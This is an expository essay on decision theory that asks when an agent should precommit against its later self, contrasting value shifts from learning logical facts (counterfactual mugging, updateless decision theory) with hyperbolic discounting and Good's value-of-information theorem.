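# Self-binding by agents whose values shift when they learn new logical facts

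## An agent that stops caring about a world once it proves the world impossible

Self-binding, also called precommitment, is when an agent acts now to ensure that its later self will follow a chosen course. Someone who signs a contract with a penalty for backing out has bound herself. An agent has reason to do this only if it expects its later self to want something different. The familiar cause of such a change is impatience, which economists model as hyperbolic discounting. A less familiar cause is learning a mathematical fact. An agent that does not know whether a mathematical claim is true has to plan for both cases. Once it proves or disproves the claim, it learns that one case was never possible and stops planning for it. The calculation alone may therefore lead its later self to disagree with its earlier self about what to do.

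### Expected utility when the mathematics is unfinished

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of its situation. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The agent lists the possible worlds (complete ways things might be), multiplies the utility of an act's outcome in each world by the probability of that world, and adds up the results:

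EU(a) = Σ P(w) × u(a, w), summed over all worlds w

It then picks the act with the highest total.

The worlds on the list usually differ in some physical respect, such as whether it will rain. They can also differ in a logical fact, which proof or computation alone can settle, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even or odd. Logical uncertainty is being unsure of such a fact because one has not done the computation, or cannot do it yet. The Alignment Forum's entry on *logical uncertainty* points out that a finite amount of computing would bring complete certainty.

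Textbook probability theory can't represent an agent learning a logical fact, because its axioms already give every logical truth a probability of 1. The philosopher Ian Hacking showed how odd this is in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; originally 1967). He pointed out that someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi could comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if that costs more than the prize.

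The usual defence of the axioms is the Dutch Book argument, according to which a person is irrational if her probabilities commit her to bets that together lose money in every possible world. Suppose some digit is even, but she gives "odd" a probability of 0.5. She should then be willing to pay $4 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is odd. But the digit is even in every logically possible world, so she loses $4 in all of them.

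Hacking responded by asking which worlds should count, and Pettigrew (2020) develops this idea into a full account in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. The worlds that count are those "personally possible" for her, meaning those not yet excluded by anything she has seen, inferred or otherwise worked out. In some of these the digit is odd and she wins $6, so she no longer faces a sure loss. Choosing an option is still irrational when some alternative does better in every world that counts.

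Logical facts constrain an agent's probabilities once she learns them. Pettigrew takes three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". An agent who has not noticed this has eight possible worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and she may assign the sentences any probabilities, even making C less likely than A. When she notices that C is "A or B", four worlds drop out, and her probability for C must be at least as high as for A and for B, and no higher than their sum. If she then learns that A and B exclude each other, three worlds remain, and the probability of C must equal that sum. On this picture, deduction and observation work the same way, since both rule out worlds. For cases where she already had a probability for the claim she has learned, Pettigrew defends the ordinary rule of conditionalizing, which sets the probabilities of the excluded worlds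 to zero and scales up the rest in proportion until they add up to 1.

### Two worlds and their weights

Suppose an agent has not yet computed a distant digit of pi. It gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two worlds, one where the digit is even and one where it is odd. Someone offers it a deal in which it loses 4 units of utility if the digit is even and gains 10 if it is odd. The agent then computes the digit and finds that it is 6.

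| | Weight on "digit even" | Weight on "digit odd" | Value of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the computation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 10 = +3 |
| After the computation | 1 | 0 | 1 × (−4) + 0 × 10 = −4 |

The two middle columns show the agent's caring measure, which is the weight it gives each possible world when trading one off against another. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the agent will give up one unit in the even world for anything more than one unit in the odd world. With a weight of 1 on the even world and 0 on the odd world, it will give up nothing in the even world, however much the odd world would gain.

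An agent's choices look the same whether it has stopped caring about a world or stopped believing it possible, though most people would call this a change of belief. Hal Finney noticed in a mailing-list exchange, *relevance of the real measure* (Finney and Dai, 2001), that a person who cares only about what happens if outcome B comes about will bet on B, just as if he expected it. Finney allowed that this was rational in a certain sense, but thought it would end badly, because what the bettor goes on to experience depends on how likely the outcomes really are, whatever he cares about.

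Economists call the same difficulty the identification problem, and *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) sets out a short proof. An agent with belief μ and utility u_s in each state s ranks acts by the sum of μ(s) × u_s. If we replace μ with any other belief μ′ that gives every state some probability, and multiply the utility in each state by μ(s)/μ′(s), the μ′ cancels. Every act keeps the same expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices. Those choices therefore reveal only the product of probability and utility, not each factor separately.

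Tsakas (2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But if money is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, because they can spend it together, the same indifference means she thinks he has a 75% chance. An observer can infer her beliefs from her bets "only if we exogenously assume her utility function to be state-independent", meaning that a given outcome has the same utility for her in every state. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious and that he would live with it until something better came along.

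The digit of pi fits this exactly. We can say that the agent's probability for "odd" fell from 0.5 to 0 while its utilities stayed the same. We can also say that its probabilities stayed at 0.5 each, while the utility of everything in the even world doubled and the utility of everything in the odd world fell to zero. The agent makes the same choices between arrangements like the one above under either description.

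Tsakas offers a partial solution. The observer adds a second variable that is correlated with the state, but in which the agent has no stake once the state is given. In the example, this variable is whether the husband was given a trial drug or a placebo. From the wife's bets on it, the observer can infer her beliefs about it in each state, and from those her belief about the state itself. For the digit, the second variable might be the printout of an unreliable calculator. But the method needs an agent that gives every state some weight. After the proof, every bet that pays only in the odd world is worth nothing to the agent, so the observer can't infer anything from its bets there.

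Some writers take the second description literally. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai (2009) considers several readings of the weights on possible worlds. They might be beliefs about which world is real or, if all the worlds are real, about which one the agent is in. They might measure how real each world is. Dai leans towards a fourth reading, on which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. He favours it because any starting set of weights looks arbitrary, and values, unlike beliefs, are allowed to be arbitrary. A commenter objected that an agent could then choose to care about worlds in which everything goes its way. Dai replied that people don't have such preferences, and that they don't adopt them for the same reason that they don't assign infinite utility to everything.

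Another commenter raised an objection that is more relevant here, that many things seem possible to us only because we have not worked out the mathematics. On Dai's reading, the agent cares about places that exist. But if the digit is even, no place exists where it is odd. So for logical facts, it is safest to use "caring" only as a name for the weight in the calculation, without claiming that what the agent cares about exists.

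### Counterfactual mugging

An agent normally has no reason to bind itself just because learning something will change its mind. In the table above, the ignorant agent would rather see the digit first and take the arrangement only if the digit is odd, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 in expectation instead of 3. Pettigrew cites a general result by Peter M. Brown that an agent planning how to respond to evidence should plan to conditionalize if it wants its future decision to be the best as judged by its present beliefs and values. The result assumes that what the agent gets depends only on which world it is in and what it does there.

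Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case that breaks the condition. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is one that would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega is asking. Paying now brings nothing. Before the toss, though, being an agent that pays was worth

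0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and being an agent that refuses was worth $0. Nesov closes off the easy exits. The deal will never come round again, and the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel branch of reality worth mentioning in which somebody collects the $10,000.

If the agent had known about the game beforehand, it could have bound itself. In Nesov's example, it signs a contract with a third party that makes it forfeit $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. On tails, the agent then has to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it will pay Omega even if it considers only the world it is in.

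This is the standard example of dynamic inconsistency. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. Both leading decision theories fail this test. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory rates it by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. Agents of either kind refuse to pay once they have seen tails.

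They differ in how long the wish to commit lasts. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction from a detailed scan of the agent. Before the scan, the causal agent will commit to paying, because its commitment will affect what the scan contains. After the scan it refuses, even if the coin is still hidden, because nothing it does can now change the prediction. The evidential agent will commit right up to the moment it sees the coin, since it treats its own decision as a sign of what Omega predicted. (All this assumes that the agent gives no probability to being the simulation inside Omega's head. An agent that does may pay under either theory.)

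An agent is reflectively stable if it has no incentive to change how it decides. An agent that will refuse to pay on tails is not reflectively stable, because before the toss it would spend up to $4,950 on a device that made it pay.

The value of the commitment depends on whom the agent expects to meet. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. This is a fair objection to commitments in general, but it is weaker against the case as Nesov states it, where Omega is known to exist and No-mega is pure speculation.

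### From coins to theorems

An agent can get into trouble with Omega without any mathematics, but people were already writing about counterfactual mugging and logical uncertainty together in 2009. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen later explained how the problem extends from coins to logical facts in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He writes that the ideas had been around for some time and that his post rests largely on conversations with other people. The ideas interest him because an agent with an incentive to rewrite itself is hard to make safe.

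Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* starts with the physical coin. A1 is the agent before the toss, and A2 is the same agent after it has seen tails. A1 gives the heads world half its weight and wants the $100 paid if the coin lands tails, but A2 gives the heads world no weight and will keep the money. So A1 has a reason to precommit, or to alter itself so that it won't decide using its updated beliefs.

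He then describes this conflict as a change of values. Unlike A2, A1 makes decisions that give up utility in the tails world for utility in the heads world. In that sense A2 has a different utility function, so A1 would understandably want to restrain it.

Benson-Tilsen argues that an agent's goals cannot obviously be separated from its beliefs. This answers the objection that the agent's goals never changed, because it always cared about whatever world is real and has simply found out which one that is. An agent's observations always leave many worlds open, and it has to weigh them against each other, typically with a prior that favours simpler worlds. The evidence does not determine that prior, which is partly a free choice, much like a value. Whether that choice is counted as part of the agent's probabilities or its utilities, A2 acts on different weights from A1.

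The identification problem partly supports him. It shows that choices cannot settle which description is right, but it does not show that there is no fact to settle, and Tsakas assumes that a real belief lies behind the choices. A1's incentive does not depend on the answer, because A1 expects to be $4,950 worse off if A2 will refuse, whether out of knowledge or indifference.

Computation can play the same role as observation. An agent is unsure of logical facts because its computing power is limited, just as it is unsure of physical facts because its data are limited. It cannot check every consequence of its beliefs, so some of the worlds it gives weight to will contain a contradiction it has not found. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of the 10^100th binary digit of pi. After ten steps, a certain idealised reasoning algorithm can do no better than about 50% on that digit, but after 10^100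 steps it will be close to certain of the value. By then it has withdrawn its weight from every world with the wrong digit. Like A1 and A2, the ignorant agent and the informed agent have different caring measures and, to that extent, different goals.

Logical facts that the agent knew from the beginning do not make its values unstable, because no earlier self gave weight to their being false. Learning new ones does, and an agent in a complicated world has to learn them. A comment under the post calls this an apparent paradox, because we naturally think of what an agent cares about as fixed, yet it seems that it cannot be if the agent has to learn mathematics. The commenter wonders whether maximising expected utility might be wrong.

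A known remedy for physical facts is for the agent to be updateless, meaning that it chooses a policy using its prior and follows that policy whatever it observes. Doing the same for logical facts would require a "thin" prior, one that stays ignorant of mathematics while the agent itself keeps using mathematics. How to build one is the open problem named in the title.

Benson-Tilsen's conclusion needs one qualification, because a shift in the weights does not by itself put the ignorant agent in conflict with the informed one. In the digit arrangement, the ignorant agent was happy to let the informed one decide. The two conflict when the payoff in one logical world depends on what the agent would do in the other, as it would if Omega used a digit of pi instead of the coin.

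In such a case A1 faces the same arithmetic as before, and it favors binding A2. But A2 knows everything A1 knew and one thing more, which is ordinarily a good reason to let it decide. A2 can also object, as the loser of a coin toss cannot, that the world for whose sake it is to pay was never possible, and that A1 gave that world weight only because A1 had not finished a calculation. The question is whether A1, which moves first, should bind A2 anyway.

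## Telling a shift caused by knowledge from a shift in discounting

Before an agent binds its later self, it should work out why the two will disagree. The disagreement can come from a finished calculation, as with the digit of pi, or merely from the passing of time. The difference matters because a commitment that protects an impatient agent from itself can deprive another agent of the benefit of learning something. The two causes are easy to confuse, since an impatient agent and a merely uncertain one can make exactly the same choices on any single day.

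### Preferences that reverse as a date approaches

A discount function gives the weight an agent puts on a benefit based on how far away it is. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of a dollar t days away by 1/(1+t), and it can have either $50 on day 10 or $80 on day 11. On day 0 the $50 is worth 50/11, about 4.5, and the $80 is worth 80/12, about 6.7, so the agent plans to wait for the $80. On day 10 the $50 is worth the full 50, while the $80 is still a day away and worth 80/2 = 40, so the agent takes the $50. Its preference flips sixteen hours before the $50 is due, solely because time has passed.

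Economists call this kind of curve hyperbolic. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which discount functions let someone keep re-evaluating a plan and still stick to it. The later self will rank plans as the earlier self did if moving the present forward multiplies the weight of every future date by the same number. Strotz showed that only exponential functions guarantee this. They give a benefit t days away a weight of k^t, for some constant k. After s days, the weight on date t is k^(t−s), which is the old weight times k^(−s) for every t. In his example, the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

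An exponential discounter therefore never reverses its preference. On every day up to day 10, it values the $80 at 1.6 × k times the $50. With k = 0.9 it always prefers to wait for the $80. With k = 0.5 it always prefers the $50, which makes it very impatient but still consistent over time.

Strotz distinguished a date from how far away it is. He might give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That weight is the same in March as in August, so it doesn't make his plans inconsistent. They become inconsistent only if the weight grows because the date is getting closer.

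He also ruled out knowledge as the cause. The man who drops yesterday's plan has learned nothing new about the future, and his tastes have not changed unexpectedly. He is in effect a different person, with the same discount function moved forward by a day. We can test for this kind of shift by supposing that we told the agent on day 0 everything it will know on day 10. If discounting causes the shift, the agent would still want its later self to wait for the $80.

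According to Strotz, someone who foresees this can either precommit, by removing options or arranging a penalty, or plan consistently, by rejecting any plan he won't follow and picking the best of the rest. An agent in our example that foresees its own behaviour knows it will take the $50, worth 4.55 on day 0, if it is free to choose. It would therefore rather have a guaranteed $55 on day 11, worth 4.58 on day 0, than be free to choose between $50 and $80.

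Strotz thought precommitment was common. He mentions Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and his own choice to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant losing interest. He was more puzzled that people don't precommit more. His explanation was that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

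### The same curve from an unknown risk

Good evidence suggests that people's answers to questions about delay follow a roughly hyperbolic curve. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) describes a finding by the psychologist George Ainslie: many people would take $50 immediately over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. This resembles the reversal above, but the finding compares answers to two different questions and does not show how the same people would answer the second one three months later.

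*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed that someone could have a good reason to answer this way. Suppose an agent discounts the future only because promised rewards sometimes fall through, at a rate λ called the hazard rate. If λ is constant and the agent knows it, the chance that a reward is still available after t days is e^(−λt), so the agent discounts exponentially.

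Usually, though, the agent would not know λ. Sozou supposed that it starts with an exponential prior, p(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k and makes small hazards likelier than large ones. To get the chance that the reward survives to time t, we average over all the hazards:

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), integrating from 0 to infinity

If k is 1 per day, this is the weight 1/(1+t) that we started with. When the uncertainty goes away, the curve becomes exponential, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out. *Why wait?* (2026) connects the two curves by using a gamma distribution, a more flexible family of priors with a shape parameter n. The curve is a hyperbola when n = 1 and approaches an exponential as n grows without limit.

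So on day 0 Sozou's agent values the $50 at 4.5 and the $80 at 6.7, as the impatient agent does. But suppose that day 10 arrives and both promises still stand. That is evidence about λ, because a high hazard would probably have destroyed them by now. The prior was proportional to e^(−λ), and the chance of surviving ten days is e^(−10λ), so the updated distribution is proportional to e^(−11λ). The expected hazard has fallen from 1 per day to 1/11. (*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the same updating rule for gamma priors in general.) The chance that the $80 survives one more day is

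S(11)/S(10) = (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12

and 80 × 11/12 is about 73, which easily beats 50. The agent waits.

| Agent | Day 0: $50 on day 10 against $80 on day 11 | Day 10: $50 now against $80 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounter, weight 1/(1+t) | 4.5 against 6.7: wait | 50 against 40: take the $50 |
| Sozou's agent, updating on survival | 4.5 against 6.7: wait | 50 against 73: wait |
| Exponential discounter, k = 0.9 | 17.4 against 25.1: wait | 50 against 72: wait |

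For Sozou's agent, learning that both promises have survived to day 10 multiplies the value of each by 11, so their ranking can't change. The hyperbolic discounter instead restarts its discount curve each day, as if it had learned nothing from the previous ten days.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, conclude that writers use "hyperbolic discounting" in two senses. Some mean that a person is more patient about distant pairs of rewards than about near ones. Others mean that a person changes her mind about the same pair as it gets closer. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example of a change of mind, someone decides in February to spend seven hours on her tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, but wants to put it off when April comes. Sozou explained only the greater patience about distant pairs.

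They say that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, that she would become more patient over time, because by April she has learned that the hazard is low and should be even more resolved not to postpone. This seems slightly too strong. In our example, the $80 is worth about 1.47 times as much as the $50 on both day 0 and day 10, because the agent's first comparison already took into account what it would learn from surviving. But they are right that the model produces no reversal.

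Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved a general version of this. An agent who updates by Bayes' rule and faces a risk that her future consumption will never happen makes consistent plans if and only if her pure time preference is exponential. Pure time preference is the discount she would apply to a reward that was certain to arrive. The risk can follow any pattern. Halevy also remarked that every experiment he knew of had questioned people at a single point in time. Such experiments can show that people are less patient about the near future, but they can't distinguish a hyperbolic discounter from Sozou's agent.

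### Reversals that the earlier self would approve

Dasgupta and Maskin's model shows that even an actual reversal doesn't prove impatience. They imagine a blackbird that can watch only one fruit bush at a time. The raspberries will probably ripen before the blackberries, but the blackberries have more calories. Either fruit may ripen early, and crows may arrive at any time and eat everything.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 calories and due on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 120 and due on day 15. As judged on day 0, each has a 6% chance of ripening on any given day before it is due, and the crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 per day. On day 0 the blackberries are worth about 59 calories in expectation and the raspberries about 53. If by day 9 neither has ripened and the crows haven't come, the raspberries are worth about 91 and the blackberries about 85. The bird valued the blackberries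 partly because they might ripen early, and it has now seen that they didn't ripen in the first nine days.

A bird that can still change bushes is better off switching, and on day 0 it would have wanted its later self to switch. Dasgupta and Maskin think evolution has given animals urges that suit such typical situations but mislead them in unusual ones. For instance, pigeons in laboratory experiments learn to commit themselves to the patient choice.

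A calculation, like an observation, can change how much an agent discounts a delayed reward. Suppose a borrower offers an agent $50 today or $80 tomorrow. The borrower will pay tomorrow with probability 0.9 if he is solvent and 0.4 if he isn't. The agent has his complete accounts but hasn't finished adding them up, so it gives a probability of 0.5 to his being solvent. Its discount factor for one day is 0.65, which makes the $80 worth $52, and it plans to wait. If it finishes the sum and finds that the borrower is insolvent, the correct factor is 0.4, the $80 is worth $32, and it takes the $50.

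From the outside this looks just like the hyperbolic agent on day 10. The agent planned to wait, then a smaller immediate reward tempted it, and its discount rate went up. But the earlier self approves. If the agent commits to waiting, it can expect $52. If it finishes the sum first and then chooses, it can expect

0.5 × $72 + 0.5 × $50 = $61

so it would pay up to $9 to keep the choice open. The hyperbolic agent would give up most of the difference between $80 and $50 to have the choice closed.

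Halevy notes that an agent's choices become inconsistent if it is uncertain about its discount rate instead of the hazard. If we put Sozou's prior on the discount rate, the average weight on a reward t days away is again 1/(1+t). But surviving to day 10 gives the agent no evidence about how much it ought to care about tomorrow, so on day 10 it has the same prior, applies the same curve from the beginning, and takes the $50. It would avoid this only by keeping the weights it chose on day 0 or by learning something about the rate.

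Governments face a version of this problem when they evaluate long-term projects. Cropper, Arrow and colleagues (2014) explain in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* that if future rates are uncertain but positively correlated, averaging over them gives a schedule of rates that declines over time. A government that revises its schedule because it has learned more about future rates is like the agent that finished the accounts, while one that restarts the same schedule every year without learning anything is like Strotz's man.

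### Christiano's argument that updating changes preferences

Learning can set the earlier self against the later one, though in the cases so far only the passing of time has done so. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare defines time consistency as following through on one's plans "absent new information". By this definition, an agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging isn't time-inconsistent, because it refuses only after learning how the coin landed. Yet its earlier self would have paid to bind it.

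Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that such cases should be treated as changes of preference after all. He begins with a creature whose goals change completely every midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday it wants to create joy. It is perfectly rational each day. On Monday it would stop the change if it could, since on Tuesday a new agent will abandon its projects. But on Tuesday it has no special reason to go back to Monday's goals. Because it is unstable, the creature would like to change itself, but Christiano doesn't think the instability gives it any further reason to help its earlier or later selves. In his view, whether to call it one agent or a series of agents is only a choice of words.

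He then argues that people are less stable than they think. At 7 AM, Paul believes there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. If either the Paul who will hear the bell or the Paul who won't has to stub his toe, he doesn't mind which. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much prefer that the other Paul stub his toe.

The natural reply is that only Paul's beliefs have changed, since he always cared about what happens to Paul and has now found out what that is. Christiano answers by changing the example so that someone duplicates Paul at 7 AM and sends the copies to two cities, one where the bell will ring and one where it won't. Until a copy knows which city he is in, he is indifferent between the two Pauls. When he hears the bell, he comes to care much more about one of them. Both Pauls are real, so this change can't come from discovering that one of them doesn't exist.

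Just before the copying, Paul knows exactly what is about to happen and cares about both of the people he will become. By the time the bell rings, his concern has narrowed. Christiano uses this to answer the objection that Paul cared about himself all along and was unsure which Paul he was. One can still insist that Paul only ever cared about the one he would turn out to be, but Christiano doubts that there is a fact about which one that is, and thinks the dispute is by then only about words. Either Paul's preferences change, or they stay fixed but refer to "the real me", and the meaning of that phrase changes.

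Christiano presents this as a fact about himself and probably about most people, not as a law of rationality, and he allows that other minds could care equally about every copy. It can also vary between one person's concerns. If Paul wants money only to do good with it, he will still pay $1 to give his double $2 after hearing the bell, because he doesn't care which of them does the good.

He applies this to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two open boxes and may take either or both. The small one contains $1,000. The big one contains $10,000 if a very accurate predictor predicted that the agent would leave the small box no matter what it saw in the big one. Otherwise the big one is empty. If the agent sees that the big box is empty, it can have $1,000 or nothing, so it should take the small box according to both causal and evidential decision theory. But an agent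 that had committed itself beforehand to leaving the small box would have found $10,000 in the big one.

On Christiano's account, the agent's preferences change when it sees the empty box. Until then it cared about all its possible selves in proportion to their probability, but now it no longer cares about those who see a full box. The conflict is clearest if the predictor works by running detailed simulations. There are then three copies of the agent: a simulated copy that sees an empty box, a simulated copy that sees a full box, and a copy outside the simulations. A simulated copy that leaves the small box helps only the copy outside, which it has stopped caring about. An altruist might well leave the box, because he is happy for someone else to do good with the money.

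Christiano says that the agent's position has the same structure as the creature's at midnight, except that the agent could have avoided the problem by closing its eyes.

### Whether it helps not to look

The midnight creature can't keep Monday's goals on Tuesday by controlling what it sees. The contrast is slightly less clear for a hyperbolic discounter, because it acts on how far away it believes a reward to be. If someone hid the calendar, it might keep planning to wait for the $80, but only until someone offered it the $50 on the spot.

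In transparent Newcomb, closing one's eyes works for an evidential agent. If it doesn't know what is in the big box, it treats leaving the small box as a sign that the big one contains $10,000. So it leaves the small box, and the predictor, having foreseen this, has filled the big one. Closing one's eyes doesn't help a causal agent, because once the predictor has acted, taking the small box adds $1,000 whatever the big one contains. The agent will therefore take it with its eyes open or shut, and the predictor, foreseeing this, leaves the big box empty. Christiano mentions closing one's eyes only as an option for evidential agents.

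Sometimes an agent can't avoid learning the result. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for the $100 only if the coin lands tails, so the agent learns the result from the request. To stay ignorant, the agent would have to leave the money where Omega could collect it without asking, which is a form of commitment.

Logical facts are also hard to avoid learning. An agent can decide not to compute a particular digit of pi, but it can't stop doing mathematics, and it may not be able to tell in advance which calculations will reveal the answer. Someone else may also do the calculation and announce the result. Moreover, free information is normally worth having. The agent with the borrower's accounts, for example, would lose $9 in expectation by refusing to finish adding them up.

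Christiano's claim holds in a weaker form. Ignorance can prevent a shift caused by knowledge if the agent can stay ignorant and its decision theory lets it benefit from doing so, but it can't prevent a shift caused by the passage of time itself.

### The reply that only beliefs have changed

Christiano's example of the two cities is his best answer to the claim that Paul has merely learned something, but it depends on the other Paul being real. With a logical fact there is no other Paul, because if a digit of pi decides whether the bell rings, only one of the two cities could have existed. Christiano observes that people's intuitions about whether to go on caring can differ depending on whether chance or logical necessity decided the outcome. I think the claim that Paul has merely learned something is therefore more convincing for mathematics than for coins. It is natural to say that an agent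 that finishes adding up the accounts has the same goals as before and better information.

The reply also points to a difference between the midnight creature and an agent that learns something, which Christiano doesn't mention. Suppose we tell the earlier self what the later self knows. The creature on Monday already knows what it will want on Tuesday, and it still objects. The hyperbolic agent on day 0 still wants to wait for the $80. But if we tell the agent in counterfactual mugging, before the toss, that the coin will land tails, it will refuse to pay just as its later self would, because the two selves disagree only when one knows something that the other doesn't.

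Another difference is whether the agent can predict which way its weights will move. An agent that updates by conditionalizing can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction, because the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its present probability. Before computing the digit of pi, the agent gives "odd" a probability of 0.5, and it expects to end up at 1 or 0 with equal chance. Sozou's agent obeys the same rule. On day 0 it gives the $80 a 1/12 chance of surviving to day 11. By day 10 the promise has either failed, with probability 10/11, or survived, in which case the chance is 11/12. The average is

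10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 11/12 = 1/12

If it expected anything else, it should already have changed its mind.

The hyperbolic agent breaks this rule in a way it can foresee exactly. On day 0 it values a dollar on day 11 at 11/12 of a dollar on day 10, but it knows that on day 10 this ratio will be 1/2.

We should apply this test to the weights, not the choices. Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, an evidential agent can't predict what it will later believe about the coin, but it knows that it will refuse to pay if the coin lands tails. So it can have a strong reason to bind itself without being impatient or updating badly.

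In all these cases, the earlier self may want to restrain the later one, but to choose a remedy, an agent needs to know what caused the shift. Calling them all changes of preference hides the cause. Exponential discounting would remove the disagreement between the earlier and later selves over the $50 and the $80, but as abramdemski and JoshuaFox point out, it doesn't remove the inconsistency in counterfactual mugging. The table has two columns for learning because the earlier self's attitude depends on whether what the agent would do in one case affects its payoff in another.

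| Test | Hyperbolic discounting | Learning, when payoffs depend only on the facts and the act | Learning, when a payoff depends on what the agent would do in another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the shift? | The passing of time | Evidence or a finished calculation | Evidence or a finished calculation |
| Can the agent foresee its direction? | Yes. The relative weight of day 11 falls from 11/12 to 1/2 | No. The expected posterior equals the prior | Not for its beliefs, though it may foresee its choice |
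| Does ignorance prevent it? | No. Hiding the calendar only delays it | Yes, but at a cost: $9 in the example of the accounts | Yes, if the agent can stay ignorant, but a causal agent may gain nothing |
| Does the earlier self defer to the later? | No. It prefers a guaranteed $55 to a free choice between $50 and $80 | Yes. It pays to keep the choice open | No. It pays to bind the later self |
| Which remedy fits? | Exponential discounting if the agent can adopt it; otherwise precommitment or consistent planning | None. It should learn the fact and then choose | A commitment made before learning, or a policy chosen by the prior |

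## Working out whether binding pays

An agent should bind its later self when, by the agent's present weights, the bound course is worth more than what the later self would do if left free. The difference is the most value it should give up for a binding device. The agent can easily underrate the value of leaving its later self free, because that self can use the results of calculations it has finished by then.

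### Why learning is normally worth having

Suppose someone offers an agent an even-money bet of $100 on whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. The agent may take either side or decline.

| | Digit even (weight 0.5) | Digit odd (weight 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on even now | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Bet on odd now | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| Compute the digit, then bet | +$100 | +$100 | $100 |

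The bet is worth $100 to an agent that can compute the digit before choosing a side, but nothing to one that has to choose now. An agent that bound itself to one side before computing the digit would give up that $100.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally. Under certain conditions, an agent never lowers its expected utility by getting free information before it chooses. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof, which is short. Let e stand for the possible answers to some question, exactly one of which is true, and let EU(A|e) be the expected utility of act A by the weights the agent would have after learning e. An agent that chooses now has to take the same act whatever the answer is, so the best it can get is

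max over A of [Σ P(e) × EU(A|e)], summed over all answers e

An agent that learns first can take a different act for each answer, which gives it

Σ P(e) × [max over A of EU(A|e)], summed over all answers e

Let A* be the act the agent would choose now. Given any answer e, the best act is at least as good as A*, because A* is still available. If we weight each of these comparisons by P(e) and add them up, we find that the expected value of choosing after learning the answer is at least as high as that of choosing now. It is strictly higher if some answer with positive probability would make another act better than A*.

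Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximise total net income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't do worse, since the government could still pick the same regime everywhere.

Others had the idea before Good. Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

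Good's proof is about experiments, but Skyrms extends it to an agent that learns only by thinking. The agent need not know what form the insight will take. It only has to trust its thinking, which means that if it supposes it will later give a claim a probability of 0.7, it gives the claim that probability now, on that supposition. Its present probability is then the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

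The theorem follows from the shape of a curve. Let v(p) be the value of the agent's best act when it gives "odd" a probability of p. If it has to take one side of the parity bet, then

v(p) = $100 × |2p − 1|

This curve is a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. Whatever the acts are, any such curve is straight or bends upwards, so the average of its heights at two points is never below its height midway between them. Suppose a partial calculation will move the agent from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chance. In both cases the agent's best bet will then be worth 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $100 = $40, so even this partial calculation is worth $40.

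### What Good's proof takes for granted

Many people treat "look before you leap, if looking is free" as a platitude. According to a piece of lore that Wheeler reports, every apparent exception hides a cost of learning. Ahmed and Salow think this is wrong, and so does the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Between them, these writers identify the following conditions:

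- The information is free. Computation never quite is. If the digit costs $120 of computing time, the agent should leave the parity bet alone.
- Finding out doesn't change what the acts lead to. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. Schwarz's example is a crime novel, which is no longer worth reading once someone has told you who did it.
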